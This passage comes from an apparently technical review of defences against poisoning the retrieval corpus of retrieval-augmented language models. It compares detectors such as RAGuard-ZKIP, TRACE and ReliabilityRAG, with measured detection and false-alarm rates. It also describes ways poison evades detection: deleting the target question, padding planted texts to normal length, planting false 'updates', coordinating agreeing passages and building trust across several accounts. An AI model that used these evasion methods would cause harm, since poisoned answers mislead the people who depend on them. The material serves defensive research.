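A defence can stop these attacks and still increase the total number of target answers. With Contriever and Llama-3-8B, TrustRAG stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases but introduced 20 target answers on other questions, and the total rose from 27 to 37. These counts come from the text search, so some of the new answers may mention the target only to reject it.

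### Removing each passage in turn: RAGuard-ZKIP

Some detectors measure each passage's influence on the answer without a clean corpus. One of them is called RAGuard, but so is a different defence that doesn't compare answers. That second RAGuard, described by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, retrieves extra passages and filters out those with improbable wording or an unusually close match to the question.

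The *RAGuard* from 2026 combines a specially trained retriever with a removal test called the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch, or ZKIP. RAGuard-ZKIP generates one answer from all k passages and then one more with each passage left out. It scores passage i as

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is missing. In the main experiments, the system removed the highest-scoring passage before giving its final answer.

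In the hotel example, removing the planted page changes the answer from "$400" to "no limit found", so the page gets a high score. But in the clean results, removing the travel policy changes the answer just as much. The uncertainty term should help distinguish the two, since poison may raise the model's uncertainty, but the researchers haven't yet measured what each term contributes. They acknowledge that the method can remove a harmless passage containing a unique fact. It can also miss small changes, because some altered figures barely change the embedding, as Patil's tax example showed. An operator should therefore compare the amounts in two answers directly.

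RAGuard-ZKIP makes k + 1 calls to the model, or six when k is 5. Running the shortened versions as one batch reduces the wait. On Natural Questions, no attacks succeeded with the defence on, but few succeeded without it. With the standard retriever, about 7 of 69 undefended attacks succeeded when the researchers poisoned 10 percent of the data, and about 10 of 190 when they poisoned 30 percent. Zero successes in 69 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent, and zero in 190 with a rate of up to about 1.6 percent.

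The test's main weakness is that poisoned passages can agree. If two pages give the limit as $400, removing one leaves the other, and the answer stays the same. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments on HotpotQA with five planted passages, at least one planted passage was enough to produce the target answer by itself in all 96 successful attacks, which suggests the problem could be serious. The RAGuard-ZKIP paper proposes repeating the test after each removal, which takes up to 10 calls to remove two of five passages. The first round would still have to pick out a poisoned passage when removing any one of them has little effect, and the paper reports no results for this version.

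### Tracing influential words: TRACE

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, relies on the agreement that defeats RAGuard-ZKIP. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability of a chosen output y:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

The gradient (∇) is taken with respect to the token's embedding xᵢ, and a larger value means that a small change to the token would alter the probability more. The method has two steps:

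1. With y set to "Yes, the answer is:", find the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. Join neighbouring tokens into phrases and keep any phrase that appears in at least four of the five passages.
2. Set y to each remaining phrase and find the three most influential tokens in each passage. Raise an alarm if the same token from the phrase is among them in at least three passages.

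If five planted pages all give the figure $400, that figure should remain after both steps, so TRACE can also reveal what the attacker wanted the model to output. TRACE needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, so operators can't use it with most models they can reach only through a provider's interface.

With these settings, TRACE detected 88 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of ordinary questions, averaged over three models and three datasets. If 1 percent of questions retrieved poisoned text, only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend it for initial screening, not for blocking answers automatically.

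| | RAGuard-ZKIP | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Change in the answer without each passage | Influential words shared by several passages |
| Access to the model | Answers and token probabilities | Weights |
| Cost for five passages | Six model calls | 3.8 seconds per question on average |
| One poisoned passage in five | The case it is designed for | 10% of cases detected |
| Several that agree | Signal weakens; no results yet | 23% detected with three, 88% with five |

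Requiring agreement among fewer passages raised TRACE's detection rate to 68 percent with one poisoned passage and 90 percent with three, but it should also cause more false alarms. Retrieving more documents has a similar effect because it gives a word more chances to recur. With 20 documents, the false-alarm rate was 85 percent and each question took 50 seconds.

Honest sources often agree too. On 17 questions where at least three harmless passages supported the correct answer, TRACE raised false alarms in 39 percent of tests. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters of passages and, like CleanBase, struggles with small attacks and agreement among honest sources.

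An operator with a clean corpus can handle poisoned passages that agree with each other by removing all the new entrants at once, then adding each one back by itself. For two new entrants, this takes three extra answers, not counting repeats, and requires no access to the model's weights.

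## What the comparison misses when poison is fluent and relevant

The comparison uses only rankings and scores, so fluent writing doesn't hide a planted document from it. If the document is missing from the clean copy and one of the probes retrieves it, it appears as a new entrant however well it is written. Fluency matters at the next step, when the operator decides whether the new document is an attack or a legitimate update.

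### One page at two companies

Suppose two companies have identical document collections, which include a page titled "Hotel spending limits: update" that raises the limit to $400. The finance director approved the increase at the first company, but at the second an attacker wrote the page and nobody approved the increase.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the new page | 1 | 1 |
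| Score | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Margin over the entry threshold | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Page it displaced | Travel policy, section 4 | Travel policy, section 4 |
| Change in the answer | $180 to $400 | $180 to $400 |
| Did the finance director approve it? | Yes | No |

Every row except the last depends only on the texts, which are the same at both companies. Any check that uses only the texts must therefore give the same result for both pages. That includes the comparison, every detector based on wording or embeddings, and a human reviewer who sees only the page.

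A check flags poisoned pages like these at the same rate (t) as harmless ones (f). When t = f, the earlier formula for precision reduces to π, the share of new entrants that are poisoned. If 10 of 1,000 new entrants are poisoned, 1 percent of the flagged pages will be poisoned, which is no better than choosing pages at random.

Real poison seldom matches an honest update word for word, so detectors usually have something to work with. Experiments can measure how much.

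### What detectors and readers notice

An operator who compared the top 10 results from clean and live retrieval would see a fluent planted document appear only in the live results for 84.6 percent of Qian's Natural Questions queries. Qian also measured how often four detectors caught these documents and documents from three earlier attacks.

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | Qian |
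|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so gibberish scores high and ordinary prose scores low. Slightly less than 5 percent of harmless passages exceed the limit of 50, so the audit caught this poison only a little more often than it would be expected to flag harmless text. This is partly because Qian had selected documents that stayed under the same limit. But a stricter limit would not help much, because the planted documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for harmless passages, whose standard deviation was 12.7. When Qian held the planted documents to a limit of 30, they still reached the top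 ten for 76.3 percent of queries.

The two learned detectors in the last rows caught about a third of the documents. Qian gives no false-positive rates for them, so it isn't clear whether they would be useful. The RAGuard detector was a simplified copy trained on the disfluent passages of Zhong and colleagues, which may have made it worse at detecting fluent ones.

People did somewhat better than chance at spotting poisoned documents. Ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated how suspicious 600 documents seemed, 150 of each of four kinds. They flagged 83.3 percent of Zhong and colleagues' passages and 56.7 percent of PoisonedRAG's, but only 14.7 percent of Qian's (22 documents), compared with 7.3 percent of harmless documents (11). The difference between Qian's and the harmless documents has a p-value of about 0.064. The data are consistent with a gap of anywhere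 from roughly zero to 14 percentage points, so readers may still be able to tell the two apart.

Even if readers do flag this kind of poison twice as often as harmless text, the flags are of little use. Among 1,000 new entrants, 10 of them poisoned, readers would flag one or two poisoned documents and about 73 harmless ones, for a precision of 2 percent. However, the annotators judged only how the texts read, and a reviewer who can ask the policy's owner has much better evidence.

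In a smaller test, three volunteers experienced in editing Wikipedia judged whether passages would pass an initial check by its patrollers. They thought 78 percent of Qian's passages would, compared with 34 percent of PoisonedRAG's. The test had no harmless passages for comparison, and nobody submitted anything to Wikipedia.

Qian's attacker also had advantages that a real one may lack. In the main results, the attacker had full access to the retriever's parameters, and exposure was lower on retrievers the attacker had not seen. The answering models were old and mostly small, such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They endorsed the false answer for 49 to 58 percent of questions, and Qian did not test stronger models. These limits affect how often the attack succeeds, but a newer answering model would not make the planted text easier to detect.

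### Removing the giveaway

Some detectors that did well in earlier studies may have been detecting the target question, which the released code for PoisonedRAG puts word for word at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from those passages and changed nothing else.

In their test, the deletion barely reduced the attacker's reach, as 93 percent of the passages were still among the ten candidates for their target question. It weakened RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues' filter for improbable wording and unusually close matches, much more. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate, the share of poisoned passages it failed to flag, rose from 19.1 to 76.3 percent.

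AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks documents by suspicion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. Unlike the miss rate, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the operator chooses for flagging documents, because it covers every possible threshold.

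The next table gives miss rates for several checks on the same passages. The last row is a reference check that mostly just looks for the question in the text.

| Check | Missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
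| Near-duplicates | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% → 0.9% |
| Looks for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% → 2.3% |

When the planted passages included the question, the reference check missed nothing and raised fewer false alarms than RAGuard. A good result on those passages is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise false content. TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better after the question was deleted because they detect groups of similar passages, and the attack still planted five similar passages per question.

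The 93 percent figure comes from a collection of only 24,295 documents, and Kumar and Sahaym expect it to be lower in one with millions. They also used the Contriever scores released with PoisonedRAG for the original collection. There, an average of 4.79 of the five planted passages reached the top five when they included the question, and 2.40 when they did not. An attacker who leaves out the question to avoid detection therefore gets fewer passages to the model, but still two or three.

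Length can also reveal planted texts. In the medical collection, every planted text was shorter than at least 95 percent of the harmless ones, and a check that only counted words caught all of them without a false alarm. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted texts to ordinary lengths. Since padding adds content as well as length, they repeated the test with three fillers: normal medical prose, the same prose with its words shuffled, and invented words. If a detector fails with all three, the added content is unlikely to be the cause.

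TrustRAG's first stage missed none of the unpadded texts but 78 to 84 percent of the padded ones, depending on the filler. RAGuard also missed none of the unpadded texts. It missed 52 percent of those padded with normal prose, but none of those padded with shuffled words, which kept the text improbable. Kumar and Sahaym first attributed the failures of RAGuard and a simple perplexity filter to length, but withdrew that claim when the shuffled filler reversed those failures.

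The padding test also shows how AUROC can mislead an operator, because a high value does not reveal whether the alarm threshold needs to move. Kumar and Sahaym's learned detector still had an AUROC of 0.953 on texts padded with shuffled words, yet at its normal threshold it missed 98.6 percent of them. Padding had lowered nearly all the poisoned texts' scores below that threshold, but most still scored higher than harmless documents. Moving the threshold to allow 5 percent false positives cut the miss rate to 32 percent.

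Their hardest test resembles a false policy revision. They took a genuine passage from the subject area, changed the fact in question and kept the passage to an ordinary length. The detector missed 95 percent of these passages on Natural Questions, all of them on the medical collection and about half on legal contracts. The retriever returned 86 percent of them on Natural Questions and 96 percent on the medical collection.

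These experiments share the limits of Kumar and Sahaym's false-positive measurements, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the problem they expose is widespread. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, at least 8 used poison that contained the target question, and 5 others used poison recognisable by its length or repetition. The results for BiRD, which penalises documents that behave like copies of the query, may also depend on the poison containing the target question, because BiRD was tested on PoisonedRAG texts.

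Mohanty and colleagues found a weakness in their own three-layer defence. On the full Natural Questions corpus, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 79 to 1 percent. They then removed the verbatim question from the poisoned documents and gave each one a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded on 62 percent of questions with the defence and 56 percent without it.

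### False claims presented as updates

One common check on a new document is whether it contradicts what the system already has. An attacker can avoid an obvious contradiction by accepting the old facts and reporting a later change. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of poison against systems that try to resolve conflicts before answering, planting one document for each of 300 questions from three datasets.

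AstuteRAG, one of the conflict-resolving systems, has the model state what it already knows and reconcile that with the retrieved passages. The table gives the share of Natural Questions responses that supported only the false answer.

| Answering model | Update-style poison, no conflict check | Update-style poison, AstuteRAG | PoisonedRAG, AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 9% | 9% |
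| Qwen3.5-Plus | 58% | 15% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 25% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 58% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 71% | 8% |

AstuteRAG held PoisonedRAG's success rate to 11 percent or less with every model, but it was much less reliable against false updates. GPT-5.2 resisted false updates well with AstuteRAG, but with FaithfulRAG, another system that resolves conflicts, it gave the false answer alone on 75 percent of questions, more than with no check at all. The questions were also about public facts, so the models could draw on their training, which they couldn't do for a company's hotel limit.

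The false updates succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG because models were more likely to follow them once they were retrieved. They were retrieved less often, reaching the top five results for 83 percent of the questions, compared with 99 percent for PoisonedRAG. Citing official-sounding sources raised their success rate only slightly, from 52 to 58 percent against AstuteRAG with DeepSeek-V3.2.

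A contradiction check flags honest updates, and it can pass a false page that explains why the old answer no longer applies. It also finds no contradiction when a planted page supplies only half of a false conclusion. Wang and colleagues conclude that defences should check whether a claimed update is traceable, verifiable and valid for the date in question.

### Reranking and reliability

A reranker can demote text that was fitted to an embedding model but doesn't answer the question well. Adding one reduced exposure to Qian's documents from 84.6 percent to 73.2 percent, but exposure rose to 79.4 percent when the documents were fitted to the same family of reranker. A more fundamental problem is that a reranker scores relevance. The page announcing a $400 limit answers the hotel question directly, so a good reranker should rank it highly at both companies.

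Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, combine relevance with agreement between documents. Their system works in four steps:

1. Have the model answer the question from each document separately, and drop documents that don't contain an answer.
2. Use a second model to test every pair of answers for contradiction.
3. Find the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, choose the one with the higher-ranked documents.
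4. Generate the final answer from that set.

Shen and colleagues prove that the set is very unlikely to contain a poisoned document if at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned, the contradiction test is accurate enough, and the number of documents is large. If the test makes no mistakes, the method works whenever fewer than half are poisoned. Both results assume that the honest documents agree with one another.

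The defence worked well against a single false document among ten. On a set of news questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without the defence fell from 77 to 45 percent when the false document ranked first. With the defence, it fell only from 76 to 70 percent, and it didn't fall at all when the false document ranked tenth.

The hotel question shows what happens when few documents contain an answer. With k set to 3, the model receives the new page, the FAQ and the booking guide. The last two give no limit, so the first step drops them, and the new page is the largest consistent set by itself. With k set to 4, the model also receives the travel policy, which contradicts the new page. There are now two sets of one document each, and the system again chooses the new page because it ranks higher. The system answers $400 at both companies.

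Preferring high-ranked documents makes more sense in web search, the setting Shen and colleagues had in mind. Search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to keep manipulated pages from reaching the top. In a dense retriever, a high rank means only that the text is close to the question, which is what a hijacker tries to achieve. The false updates of Wang and colleagues had an average rank of 1.4 when they reached the top five on Natural Questions.

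A version of ReliabilityRAG for longer lists depends even more on rank. It draws small random samples from 50 documents. Each document is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the first is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. In a test with planted instructions, a malicious document reached the final set for 61.4 percent of questions when it ranked first and 0.8 percent when it ranked 50th.

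Coordinated documents defeat the method more directly, because they agree with one another and can form the largest consistent set. When Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter of this kind against five planted passages per question, it missed 79 to 100 percent of them, depending on the collection. Five passages can exceed the limits in the proofs, so the result doesn't contradict the proofs, but it shows how few documents an attacker needs to exceed those limits when k is 10.

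Shen and colleagues also allow explicit reliability scores in place of rank. An operator could give official policies a higher score than pages anyone can edit. At the second company, this would settle the hotel conflict in favour of the travel policy. At the first company, the approved update would need an equally high score, or the system would keep giving the old limit. If an attacker took over the account that publishes official policies, the planted page would get the high score too.

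### Independent corroboration

Requiring a second source helps only if the attacker doesn't control that source too. If each source has a 5 percent chance of carrying a particular false claim, the chance that three independent sources all carry it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If one person wrote all three, or the other two copied the first, the chance is still 1 in 20.

Several language models are not independent sources when they all read the same documents. Mohanty and colleagues had three models from different companies vote on each answer. When all the retrieved text was poisoned, the models' agreement score was 0.96 out of 1, and they were wrong 99 percent of the time. The researchers had expected their defence to work as long as less than half of the retrieved text was poisoned, but the limit was about 21 percent on Natural Questions, and 25 and 56 percent on two other collections.

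It is better to have one model answer from each document separately and take a majority vote, because a planted document can then influence only one vote. Qian found that with five documents, this method cut the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 57.5 to 38.2 percent. With ten documents, the share was 31.4 percent, but answering took ten times as long as usual.

One likely reason a single planted document can so often determine the answer is that most retrieved documents offer no useful support for any answer. In the web results that Shen and colleagues collected for Natural Questions, only 31 percent of the documents contained the correct answer word for word. If one of five retrieved documents supports the correct answer and another supports the attacker's, the two answers have equal support.

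An attacker who plants several documents gets several votes on the answer, and publishing them on different sites or through different accounts makes them look independent. To catch this, the operator has to trace each claim to its origin and count documents that share an author, an upload or an earlier source as one. The comparison can help by showing which pages entered the corpus together and support the same new answer. The operator should treat those pages as a single source until there is evidence that they are independent.

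Requiring corroboration also delays true updates. On the day the first company raises its limit, only one page gives the new figure. If three older pages still list $180, a majority vote rejects the correct answer. Many internal rules also have only one authoritative source, and any other page that states the rule just repeats that source, so its agreement adds no evidence.

### Provenance

In the example of the two companies, the pages differ only in whether the finance director approved them. The evidence most closely tied to that difference is provenance, the record of where a document came from and who authorised it. A page uploaded from an ordinary employee's account without approval from finance is suspect even if its wording is perfect. Extra copies from other unapproved accounts do not make it less suspect, which gives provenance an advantage over majority voting.

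Published experiments give little evidence of how well provenance works in practice. Kumar and Sahaym gave the planted documents their own source identifiers, so the identifier alone perfectly separated poisoned documents from harmless ones. They therefore do not treat any result that relied on the identifier as evidence of detection. Their threat model also relies on a login system to stop one person from opening many accounts, and they did not test coordinated accounts. This gap matters for systems that raise a source's rating over time, because an attacker could build up ratings by publishing harmless pages from several accounts before planting a false one.

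A compromised trusted source is harder to deal with. If the attacker controls the finance department's account, the planted page passes every source check and may come with an approval. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would miss a trusted document whose figures an insider had altered. They suggest adding a check like Patil's, which extracts individual figures and compares them with a register built from several sources. This check would miss the false limit if the register copied new limits from the finance department's pages, because the register would then contain the same false figure.

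The operator therefore needs a record that the same account cannot change. For the hotel limit, this could be the setting in the expense software that decides which claims get paid, provided that different staff control it. If the software still rejects claims above $180 after the new limit should have taken effect, the limit may be false, or the software may not have been updated yet. For a medical or legal rule, the operator can check the regulator's own publication. Many pages on the open web have no such record, and there is nobody the operator can call to confirm them.
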